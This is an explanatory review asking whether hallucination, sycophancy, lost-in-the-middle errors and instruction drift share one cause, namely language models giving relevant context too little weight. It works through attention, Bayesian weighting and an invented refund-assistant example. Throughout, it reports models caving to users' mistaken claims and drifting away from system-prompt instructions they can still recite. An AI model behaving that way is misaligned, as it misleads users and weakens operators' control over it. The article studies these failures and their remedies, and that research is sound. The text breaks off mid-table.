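# Neglect of relevant context as a shared cause of hallucination, sycophancy and instruction drift

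## What are the four failures, and what is the proposed common cause?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These chatbots share four persistent faults. They stop following instructions as a conversation gets longer, miss facts in the middle of a long document, state things that are false, and agree with users who are wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these faults one or two at a time. One hypothesis is that all four occur because the model gives too little weight to relevant parts of its input.

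### What a model works from

Models process text as tokens, short pieces that average roughly three quarters of a word, according to a rule of thumb in Outcome School's *What is the Lost in the Middle Problem in LLMs*. The context is all the text a model has available when it produces the next token, including its own output so far. The context window is the maximum length of that text. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude, lists windows of up to one million tokens and warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

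A context usually opens with a system prompt, text in which whoever runs the chatbot sets out how it should behave. Documents, the user's messages and the model's replies come after it. The model also has stored knowledge from training, held in billions of fixed internal numbers, which lets it name the capital of France without a document. Context and stored knowledge can conflict, for instance when one shop's rules differ from those of most shops.

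In an invented example, a furniture retailer sets up an assistant to handle refunds. The system prompt runs to 5,000 tokens, nearly all of it the company's refund policy, and opens with an instruction to answer refund questions only from that policy and to name the clause. The general rule, near the top, allows returns within 30 days. Clause 9, about halfway down, cuts this to 14 days for clearance goods. A customer who received a clearance lamp three weeks ago writes in, convinced that the company gives everyone 60 days. The right answer is that clause 9 rules out a refund.

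For clause 9 to affect the reply, information has to travel from its tokens to the place where the model is writing. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, attention does this work. For each new token, an attention unit (a "head") computes a score $s_j$ for every token $j$ in the context. The score measures how well one list of numbers belonging to token $j$, its key, matches another list that the current position produces, its query. The head converts the scores into weights and then uses the weights to average a third set of lists, the values $v_j$:

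$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, so giving one passage more attention leaves less for the others. Suppose clause 9 is 50 tokens long. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the clause 1% in a context of 5,000 tokens and 0.1% in one of 50,000. Trained heads give some tokens more weight than others. If every token in the clause scores 3 points above all the others, each gets about twenty times the weight of a token outside the clause. The clause's share is then 17% in the short context but, with the same scores, only 2% in the long one. This shrinkage is called attention dilution, and a head can offset it only by scoring the clause higher still. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the same constraint as an "attention budget" that every new token depletes.

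A passage's share of attention does not measure its influence on the answer. A model has many layers with many heads in each, so clause 9 has no single share. Some tokens also draw heavy attention while contributing almost nothing. For this reason, Xiang (2026) calls attention weights a misleading proxy in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, a study of how prompts lose their influence on a model. Some newer models also include layers that have no attention weights. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* that these layers instead write each token into a running summary, with a gate that controls how much each token contributes.

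### The four failures

Instruction drift is a model's declining obedience to earlier instructions as a conversation or task goes on. For example, a chatbot told to always reply in French starts replying in English after a while. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between pairs of chatbots. The retailer's assistant might cite clauses faithfully in its first few replies, but when the lamp comes up after twenty messages about delivery slots and assembly, it answers that most shops allow about a month, without citing a clause.

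The lost-in-the-middle effect can occur without a conversation. A model can find a phone number on the first or last page of a long file but fails to find it on a page halfway through. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this as a dramatic form of a wider position bias, in which the beginning and end of a long input influence the model more than the rest. In the refund case, the assistant applies the 30-day rule from the top of the policy, misses clause 9, and grants the refund. It replies correctly if clause 9 is moved to the top.

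Position bias favours the beginning of the input, where the system prompt sits, but in instruction drift the system prompt loses its influence. Giving less weight to distant text therefore cannot fully explain both failures. *Beyond the Black Box* describes two opposing pressures inside the transformer, one favouring early tokens and one favouring nearby tokens. A single explanation is therefore possible, but it would have to specify which pressure is stronger and when.

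Hallucinations can be contextual or closed-book. A contextual hallucination contradicts the text in the model's context or is not supported by it, as when a summary gives a date for a meeting that the minutes never mention. The retailer's assistant would make this kind of error if it offered the customer store credit less a 10% restocking fee when no clause provides for either. A closed-book hallucination comes from the model's stored knowledge when nothing in the context could correct it, as when a chatbot gives the wrong birth year for a minor poet. If the customer asked a general-purpose chatbot that had never been given the policy, and it replied that the retailer allows 45 days, the answer would be just as false, but the chatbot would not have neglected clause 9, because the clause was not in its context.

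Papers often use "hallucination" without saying which kind of error they mean, and the difference matters for any claim about causes. In *SinkTrack*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) use the word for content inconsistent with the input. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses it for any falsehood that a model asserts with high confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist however the prompt is changed, perhaps because the model lacks the fact, from errors that a model makes although it can produce the fact under another phrasing. The second group includes many closed-book errors, which occur when the prompt supplies no source text, so getting a fact wrong despite being able to produce it is not evidence that a model neglected its context.

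Finally, factual sycophancy is when a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject, because the user appears to believe it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, then apologises and reverses its answer when the user politely doubts it. The retailer's assistant would do the same if it cited the 14-day limit to a customer who asked neutrally, but confirmed a 60-day window to one who insisted on it.

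One reply can show several of these failures at once. Suppose that at the twenty-fifth message the assistant agrees with the customer that 60 days applies. The reply contradicts the policy, breaks the instruction to answer only from the policy, and defers to a customer who is wrong, and the clause that should have prevented it is in the middle of a long prompt. The published categories overlap too. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, discusses sycophancy under the causes of hallucination. If a study counts the same reply in two categories, it will find that the two failures occur together simply because of the double counting. Researchers can separate the failures by changing one thing at a time, such as deleting the customer's claim, moving the clause or starting a fresh conversation, and seeing which change restores the correct answer.

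### One hypothesis in three strengths

"The model neglects relevant context" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The strong form holds that all four failures occur because attention to the relevant text is too low. On this view, clause 9 gets 2% of the attention when it needed 17%, and raising its share would fix the reply.

In the behavioural form, relevant text changes the output too little, whatever the mechanism. Several heads might attend heavily to clause 9 while the model still bases its reply on stored knowledge about ordinary shops. That would be neglect under the behavioural form but not under the strong form. The natural measure for the behavioural form is contextual influence, the change in an answer's log-probability from adding a piece of context.

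Under the weak form, the model misjudges how much weight each passage deserves. It may give clause 9 too little weight, the customer's message too much, or both.

If the strong form is read as a causal claim, it implies the behavioural form, which in turn implies the weak form. Evidence for a weaker form does not support a stronger one. For example, an experiment in which a model gives too much weight to a user's opinion fits the weak form but does not support the strong one.

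The weak form risks being trivially true, because almost any wrong answer to a question that the context settles looks, after the fact, like misjudged weight. To avoid this, it needs a standard for the right weight that does not depend on whether the answer turned out to be correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, supply one for factual claims, which judges the weight by the support available when the model answers. If the retailer had changed its rules that morning and the customer happened to be right about the 60 days, an assistant that stuck to the policy in its prompt would still have weighed the policy and the customer's claim correctly. Instructions need a different standard, because an instruction such as "name the clause" is not evidence for anything, and the weight it should get depends on the authority of whoever wrote it.

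The two stronger forms of the hypothesis have trouble explaining sycophancy. In the refund case, there is a policy for the model to neglect. In the dinosaur exchange, the context contains only a question, the model's first answer and an expression of doubt, so the first answer is the only thing the model could under-weight. When a user states a mistaken belief along with the question, there is no first answer either. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the user's assertion receives more weight than its evidence warrants, which fits only the weak form. Closed-book hallucination is even harder for all three forms to explain, because the context contains no relevant passage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such errors to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. The hypothesis therefore covers, at most, hallucinations that occur when the relevant text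 is in the context.

### Who has proposed it

No published work appears to state the hypothesis for all four failures together. The hypothesis combines partial claims that do not all support the same conclusion.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, come closest to proposing a common cause for these failures, and their proposal is one of the oldest. They attribute sycophancy, distraction by irrelevant sentences and some factual errors to the transformer's attention mechanism. But the problem they describe is too much weight on irrelevant text, rather than neglect of relevant text, and their remedy is to have the model rewrite the prompt without the irrelevant parts. They do not test drift in long conversations.

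Other authors link two failures at a time. Liu and colleagues call the shift of attention towards recently generated text a primary cause of both hallucination and forgotten instructions, which is the strong form of the common-cause claim for two of the four failures. Li and colleagues suspect that fading attention to the system prompt produces drift, and add that a drifting chatbot becomes more prone to hallucinate. MIT's news article *Unpacking the bias of large language models* suggests that correcting position bias could also help chatbots stay on topic in long conversations, though it presents this only as a hope.

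Other papers make claims about only one failure. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes loss of contextual alignment as a primary driver of hallucination. In its example, the prompt is about a little-known man called Elon Ganor, but the model's prediction shifts to Elon Musk. Genadi and colleagues find that the attention heads with the most influence over sycophancy attend disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. Both findings are credible, but nobody has shown that they describe the same underlying problem. *Epistemic Traps* does link sycophancy and hallucination, but on quite different grounds, treating both as cases of pursuing a stand-in for the real goal.

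### Why it matters which form is true

If the four failures had one cause, they might have one remedy, possibly a simple one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, got 0 of 400 answers right on an artificial task that required it to recall a value from much earlier in the prompt. It got 399 right when the correct value was restated near the question. A retailer could do something similar by pasting clause 9 next to each refund question. The hypothesis ought to predict whether that would also stop the assistant from giving in to the customer.

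If the failures had separate causes, they would need separate fixes. A forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that on long tasks, repeating an early warning just before a risky step should help an AI agent whose earlier context has "washed out", but not one that never looked for the danger or one whose values are flawed. The post proposes this as a test and reports no results. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses separate internal adjustments for hallucination and sycophancy, each with a gate that controls when it applies.

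A remedy for the wrong cause can also do harm. He et al. consider sycophancy alongside what they call contextual stubbornness, in which a model keeps its old answer although the context warrants a new one. The retailer's assistant would be stubborn if it kept quoting 14 days after the company had put a revised policy in the prompt. Making the assistant more responsive to context in general may lead it to accept the revision, but also the customer's claim of 60 days, and both effects can reverse if it is made harder to sway. He et al. therefore reduce the model's attention to the user's unsupported claims and increase its attention to the evidence in the same prompt. This corrects how the model weighs parts of its context, rather than a simple neglect of context.

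## How can one tell that a model gives context too little weight?

To show that a model neglects a passage, researchers must know how much the passage changed the answer and how much it should have.

### Measuring influence

The simplest way to find how far a passage moves an answer is to run the model with and without it. For a question $q$, a context $c$ and an answer $a$, contextual influence is

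$$I(a) = \log p(a \mid c, q) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

For a single passage $s$, the comparison is with the same context minus that passage:

$$I_s(a) = \log p(a \mid c, q) - \log p(a \mid c \text{ without } s,\ q)$$

Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses the lamp refund 10% of the time when clause 9 is missing and 30% when it is present. The clause triples the probability of the right answer, an influence of log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. But the clause settles the question, so the probability ought to be close to 100%, and the assistant still neglects the clause despite being influenced by it.

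*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much the context changes the probability of each next token, then scales that difference up or down to control how much the context shapes a reply. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) measures how far the log-probability of a reply drops when the model can no longer read a passage.

Removal can understate influence. If the policy gives the 14-day limit twice, or the assistant quoted clause 9 in an earlier reply, deleting the clause changes little because the limit is still there to read. Log-probabilities also have a ceiling, so an answer that starts at 95% can gain only 0.05. Comparing two rival answers avoids the ceiling, because the difference between their influences is the change in the log-odds:

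$$I(B) - I(A) = \log\frac{p(B \mid c,q)}{p(A \mid c,q)} - \log\frac{p(B \mid q)}{p(A \mid q)}$$

Other measures summarise the shift across all possible answers. The persuasion score in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) is zero when a context changes nothing and grows as the answers shift. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead measures movement towards a chosen target. Neither score shows whether the shift was the right size, and a large shift can be a bad sign. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Qwen3 without its reasoning mode shifted its beliefs the most in response to evidence and had the least accurate probabilities of the models tested.

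### How much influence is warranted

For factual claims, Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift the odds between two answers, A and B. It multiplies the prior odds of B over A by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if B were true than if A were. When a source chooses between the two answers and is right with probability $r$, its ratio is $r/(1-r)$. A source that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, and one right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5.

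These figures assume that there are only two possible answers and that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. With four answers and evenly spread mistakes, the 90% source would have a ratio of 27. If the source and the model both learned the fact from the same website, the source would deserve less weight. A reliable report of weak evidence is still weak evidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which someone draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour. If 80% of the chips in the red urn and 20% of those in the blue urn are red, and the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, a report of "red" favours the red urn by a ratio of only 2.1.

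A model can depart from Bayes' rule by giving the wrong weight to any of its inputs. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) follows the economist David Grether, who in 1980 gave prior odds and new evidence separate weights. With several sources, the log-odds become

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = w_0 \log(\text{odds before}) + \sum_i w_i \log(\text{ratio}_i)$$

A source's weight is the exponent on its likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule sets every weight to 1. A model neglects a source when it gives it a weight below 1, and over-weights it when the weight is above 1. For example, halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 reduces a ratio of 9 to its square root, 3. A user who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5, and counting what that user says four times raises it to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

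### Three cases

In each case below, the model's stored knowledge favours A over B by 4 to 1, so P(A) is 0.80 before the model reads any context.

| Case | Context | Warranted P(A) | Fault | Resulting P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 90% source says B | 0.31 | Source gets half weight | 0.57 |
| 2 | A 60% user says B, but A is true | 0.73 | User counts four times | 0.44 |
| 3 | The source says B, the user says A | 0.40 | Source gets half weight | 0.67 |
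| 3 | The source says B, the user says A | 0.40 | User counts three times | 0.60 |

In case 1, the model neglects context. The odds for A should fall from 4 to 4/9, but they fall only to 4/3, so the model keeps its old answer. In case 2, the model is sycophantic. The user's word is weak evidence and should barely lower the model's confidence, but the model changes its answer.

A general remedy for neglect can make sycophancy worse. Doubling the weight of everything in the context repairs case 1, because it raises the source's ratio from 3 back to 9. In case 2, the same change counts the user eight times, and P(A) falls to 0.14.

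In case 3 the model should favour B, but giving the source too little weight or the user too much leads it to A. Deleting the user's message shows which fault is responsible. The model that gives the source half weight still favours A, with P(A) at 0.57, while the model that over-weights the user switches to B, with P(A) at 0.31.

A model that trusts its own memory too much can also look like one that neglects context. In case 1, P(A) would again be 0.57 if the model gave the source full weight but treated its memory as 12 to 1 rather than 4 to 1. Varying the source's reliability separates these explanations. A source that is right half the time carries no information, so P(A) would stay at 0.80 for a model that halves the source's weight but rise to 0.92 for one that overweights its memory. With a source that is right 99% of the time, P(A) would be 0.29 and 0.11 respectively.

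Averages can also hide the pattern of neglect. A source that gets half its due weight on average might get half weight in every conversation, or full weight in half of them and none in the rest. Arnold and colleagues found a strong all-or-nothing effect. Given identical evidence, models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the reporter, in 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and in 77% when it described a Black one.

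### Models need not be Bayesian

Bayes' rule is a standard for judging updates, and Shapira and colleagues stress that it does not describe how models work. Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial text can learn from examples in its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly notes that this result does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

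Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news source gave a different figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models did little better than chance at shifting their answers further toward the figures from more reliable sources. A source's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Shapira and colleagues tested newer models and found that these followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate. Models may use reliability better when the prompt states it than when they have to infer it from a source's name.

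Outside such experiments, nobody knows the exact reliability of a source. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model's own probability estimates. It elicits the model's probability for an outcome, and for the evidence if the outcome does or does not occur, and calculates from these what the model's updated belief should be. Before any user gave an opinion, the typical gap between that figure and the model's actual updated belief ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B on a scale from 0 to 1. This method checks only consistency, so a model that overestimated a source's reliability would pass if it updated in line with that estimate.

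Atwell and colleagues also found that when models had moved too little on the evidence, a user's opinion in the same direction usually brought them closer to the Bayesian answer. Sycophancy can thus make a model look better calibrated even though it still gives the evidence too little weight.

A small update can also be correct when the earlier belief rests on a lot of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a coin with an unknown bias to distinguish a belief from the amount of evidence behind it. An observer who has seen 4 heads in 8 tosses and one who has seen 32 in 64 both put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.50. After eight more heads in a row, the first should move to 0.72 and the second only to 0.55.

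### Attention, removal and internal interventions

Attention weights are a poor substitute for removal tests, even though the model already computes them when it generates the answer, while each removal test needs another run.

Trained models direct much of their attention to tokens that contribute almost nothing, often the very first one in the context. Information also travels indirectly, which Xiang calls relay. The word "clearance" in the customer's message might pick up the content of clause 9 in one layer, and the model could read it from there in the next. Attention to the clause itself would then look low even though its content reached the answer. In the small model Pythia-160m, attention to a prompt predicted how fast the prompt's internal trace faded only around steps 512 to 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. Earlier in training, the attention weights did not capture the relay,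 and later the uninformative tokens dominated them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that averaging attention over all heads identifies influential text well in some models and badly in others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head attended to the three relevant distances, but the average across heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary word. The researchers then gave each head its own coefficient, learned from 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples. This weighted attention predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that run many removals for every new question. An average share of 2% for clause 9 is therefore not evidence of neglect, and the strong form of the hypothesis needs evidence about the heads whose attention predicts the effect of removing text.

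Removing a passage shows whether it affects the answer, but not where in the model its influence is lost. To find where, researchers change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. In activation patching, they run the model on two nearly identical prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false context, such as "Paris is in England", with an instruction either to follow it or to ignore it. In each of three model families, they found a single direction within one layer that controlled whether the model answered from the context or from memory. They found it in models trained for this task, but it also worked in versions without that training. This shows that a model can have something like a general dial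 for reliance on context. Adjusting it would be enough to fix case 1, but case 2 would require the opposite adjustment.

Interventions need controls because disturbing almost any part of a network can change its output. Xiang boosted attention to the prompt and, as a placebo, gave an equally strong boost to a passage of the same length just after it. Xiang compared the effects on an exponent that describes how fast the prompt's trace fades. In the last layer measured, a moderate boost to the prompt lowered this exponent by about a quarter, while the placebo lowered it by 3%. Even a well-controlled intervention shows only that a component can change the answer, and the original error may have begun elsewhere.

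### Four tests of a shared cause

Researchers could find neglect behind several failures without knowing whether it had the same source each time. Four tests bear on that question.

If one fault causes all four failures, a model with more of one should usually have more of the others. General ability could produce the same pattern, since weak models do badly at most things. Shapira and colleagues note that models also differ in how readily they change their first answers, and control for this by comparing the same model with and without measures against sycophancy.

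In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a supposedly trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic but also less willing to accept credible corrections. Because the two kinds of updating rise together, sycophancy increases as stubbornness decreases. A difference in overall responsiveness to context would explain this pattern, but a shared tendency to neglect context would not.

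**Do the failures use the same components?** Similar internal patterns are weak evidence that they do, because a pattern can predict a behaviour without contributing to it. Shapira and colleagues selected the 1,000 weights (the fixed numbers a model learns in training) that most supported sycophancy, then repeated the selection using only cases where the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the weights appeared in both sets. The overlap was 70–85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, and far less than a third when they selected weights for recalling facts. This is good evidence that the behaviours share some components, but the same component can play different roles in two behaviours, and the components two failures share need not be what goes wrong in either.

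**Does a remedy for one failure help the others?** This test is more direct because it changes the model. When Shapira and colleagues set the sycophancy weights to zero, sycophancy fell, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. Even if a remedy did reduce several failures, it might work through a different mechanism for each. A remedy that fails to transfer doesn't rule out a shared cause either, because it may be too weak or may act after the point where the failures diverge.

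If researchers made serious attempts to change hallucination, sycophancy or instruction drift without changing the others and never succeeded, that would be the strongest evidence for a single cause. It would not be proof, however, and one success would count against a single cause only if the intervention acted early enough. For example, a filter that blocked every reply promising a 60-day refund would stop the assistant from agreeing with the customer without changing how it handles clause 9, but this would not show why either error occurs. Changing how the model weighs the customer's claim would be more informative if it removed the sycophancy but the assistant still missed clause 9 in conversations where the customer made no claim. Sycophancy would then have at least one cause of its own, although the two failures might still share another.

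## Why do instructions lose force as a conversation grows?

Of the four failures, instruction drift looks most like neglect, because the system prompt is still in the context when the model stops following it. Attention dilution from the added length is the obvious explanation, but a growing conversation also fills with new requests, new subjects and the model's own replies.

### The first measurements

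Li and colleagues measured drift in 2024 by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to always be joyful. After eight rounds, the researchers went back and replaced the message one copy had received in each round with a test question, such as what it would do as a tourist in London. A short program scored each new answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

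Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 Chat 70B followed its own system prompt less as each one went on, and gradually took up the other speaker's instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo held up better but still lost about 10% of its stability. Drift also occurred when the other speaker had no system prompt, so it did not depend on a competing instruction.

The researchers then tracked how much attention one head in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Length alone doesn't explain this pattern, because if attention were spread evenly, a 200-token prompt's share would shrink with every new token, whoever wrote it, from 10% in a context of 2,000 tokens to 1% in one of 20,000. Li and colleagues suggest that in the model's internal representation, its own text stays close to the system prompt, while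 the user's messages bring in unrelated material. Their measurement covers one head and 12 conversations, in a different model from the ones that drifted. As they acknowledge, it shows only that falling attention and drift occur together.

To test a remedy, they devised split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention $\pi$ to a power:

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

The other weights shrink so that the total remains one. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 1% becomes 10% and a share of 10% becomes 32%. Split-softmax made Llama 2 Chat 70B more stable, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages had a similar effect on accuracy. When both methods reduced accuracy by the same amount, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better late.

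### How fast a prompt's trace fades

Xiang measured the fading inside the model, with conversation taken out of the picture. The method gives a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then compares the activations $h$ and $h'$ at the same point in that text. Any difference must come from the prompts. Xiang calls it the prompt offset, and found that it shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tokens $t$ since the prompt:

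$$\delta(t) = \lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the offset, just as a fixed prompt's share of attention would fall to a tenth if attention were spread evenly over the text. Trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so 20–28% of the offset would remain. Untrained models of the same design, with random weights, had exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5, which would leave 32–63%.

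Training makes the trace fade faster. In the untrained networks, most of the late offset beyond the first layer came by relay, the indirect route through later tokens, and the relayed part barely decayed. In Pythia-160m, relay began to weaken between training steps 128 and 512. How much the prompts differed hardly affected how fast the trace faded. In the last layer measured, the exponent was 0.69 when one word was changed and 0.70 when the prompts were two unrelated sentences.

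Xiang also proved an upper limit on the offset. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers,

$$\delta(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on $t$ or $P$. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that certain activations stay away from zero. Dilution limits what later tokens can read directly from the prompt to something proportional to $P/t$, and relay through further layers adds only logarithmic factors. If the text after the prompt is the same, the prompt's influence on the next token must therefore eventually vanish.

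The limit is far too loose to explain drift in a real conversation. It becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, this gap is typically 17 or 18, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than ten million. For a 25-token prompt, the limit would become informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens, but Xiang measured about 2,000. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models.

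An intervention gives better evidence about the cause. Xiang added a bonus to the prompt's attention scores that grew with the logarithm of the context length, just enough to cancel dilution if attention were spread evenly. Early in training, this nearly stopped the decay. In the fully trained model, it cut the decay exponents from 0.56–0.98 to 0.11–0.29. A version tuned to each attention head reversed the decay, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at least 140%. A placebo boost to other text had much less effect, so dilution probably drives the fading in these models.

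When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was told to answer only in French, a milder bonus raised the share of long replies written entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the share of outputs in which the larger model talked about the instruction in the second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced it to keep writing after its story had ended.

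A constant bonus of the same average strength worked about as well as the growing one, so extra attention to an instruction can help even if dilution did not cause the lapse. In eight-turn conversations, with 32 conversations per condition, the gains were too small to be conclusive. All the models were tiny by current standards, at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the decay measurements used versions without chat training.

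*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella et al., 2026) studied somewhat larger models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Attention to the prompt was near zero throughout generation when the input was 1,446 tokens long, and substantially higher when it was 192. However, these figures are averages over the heads of the last layer, and such averages are a poor guide to how much the prompt influences the output.

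### Competing requests and content

Some drift appears when a conversation is still too short for length to explain it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each. The follow-up messages either said "Continue" or asked for improvements, such as more novelty or an extra component. Six turns filled at most 6.3% of a model's context window.

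Requests for improvement lowered adherence more than the same number of "Continue" turns. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was asked for improvements, the share of its proposals that departed from a constraint rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. "Continue" produced no such jump, and GPT-5.4 barely changed under either condition.

The models could still recite the constraints. When Kruthof asked them to in a separate copy of the conversation, their accuracy averaged 97%. Yet the share of final proposals that departed from a constraint the model had recited correctly ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are uncertain, because GPT-5.4 as judge gave every model a higher rate, and most of the departures Opus found stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters, who did not know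 which condition they were seeing, found outright violations in 8% of single-reply proposals and 37% of those written under pressure.

Neglect can explain why an assistant fails to follow an instruction it can still repeat, while simple forgetting cannot. The retailer's assistant might repeat its instruction to name the clause whenever asked, yet give that instruction little weight when answering a customer who wants a quick reply.

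The subject of a conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' activations over conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. The activations stayed close to the usual assistant pattern in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated the effects of length and content in sessions with coding agents, systems that write and run code over many steps. They took snapshots at 12 points in a 9,643-step session and asked 23 models unrelated questions after each one. In a fresh chat, a model asked for its favourite programming language typically replies that it has no preferences. After the coding session, it might choose Python. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a 0–3 scale of assistant-like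 behaviour after the coding session than after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. Scrambled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects to the original.

Length alone cannot explain that gap, though competition for attention might, since real code could attract higher attention scores than filler. But the habit of denying preferences comes from training, and no instruction in the context required it. If anything, the session influenced the model too much, so this was not a case of neglected context.

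In a second test, Ding and colleagues did give an instruction, ending the context with a request for one command and no introduction. Four Anthropic models broke this rule more often after the coding session than after filler, even though the rule was the last thing they had read. Newer models in the wider study mostly followed such format rules.

### Imitation and training

A model also reads its own earlier replies. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction*, a conceptual paper from 2026 with no measurements, proposes that a system's inferences increasingly rely on its own prior reasoning, which stays in the context as the conversation goes on. Xiang found that generated text can carry a prompt's influence after the prompt's internal trace has faded. A simple classifier given a few words written 512 tokens after the prompt could tell with 81–84% accuracy which of two languages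 the prompt had used. The model's first words had followed the prompt's language, and its later words continued the text already there. The classifier could no longer detect changes of detail, phrasing or genre.

Imitating its earlier replies should therefore help a model follow an instruction until it lapses, and then make further lapses more likely. If the retailer's assistant answers twenty questions about delivery slots without citing a clause, it may also fail to cite one when the customer asks about the lamp.

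Training may contribute too. Li and colleagues attribute drift to models being trained on continuous text or single exchanges but used in long conversations. Training on human feedback increased Llama 2 7B's attention to the system prompt but did not stop that attention from declining.

*DIAL* (2026) provides a more direct test, because its method steers the model towards a chosen trait at every token, so later text cannot dilute the steering as it can dilute a prompt at the start. But the trait still scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 than when the model received the same requests one at a time. The score was 0.75 by the tenth turn, while a version trained with earlier conversation before half its training requests stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. So too little training on long conversations can weaken control of a model even when there is no distant instruction to neglect.

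Training also sets the behaviour a model drifts back to. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models played sarcastic or cold characters for 100 turns. The sarcastic characters became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, both moving towards each model's default style. This could happen because the prompt lost influence or because training steadily favours pleasant replies.

### What reminders can do

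If instructions lost force only because they were far back in the conversation, repeating them should largely solve the problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages.

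The researchers varied the content and timing of the reminders. Some came on a fixed schedule and others only when the score moved by more than about 4.3 points. Each reminder affected only the next reply and then disappeared from the conversation.

| Reminder | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
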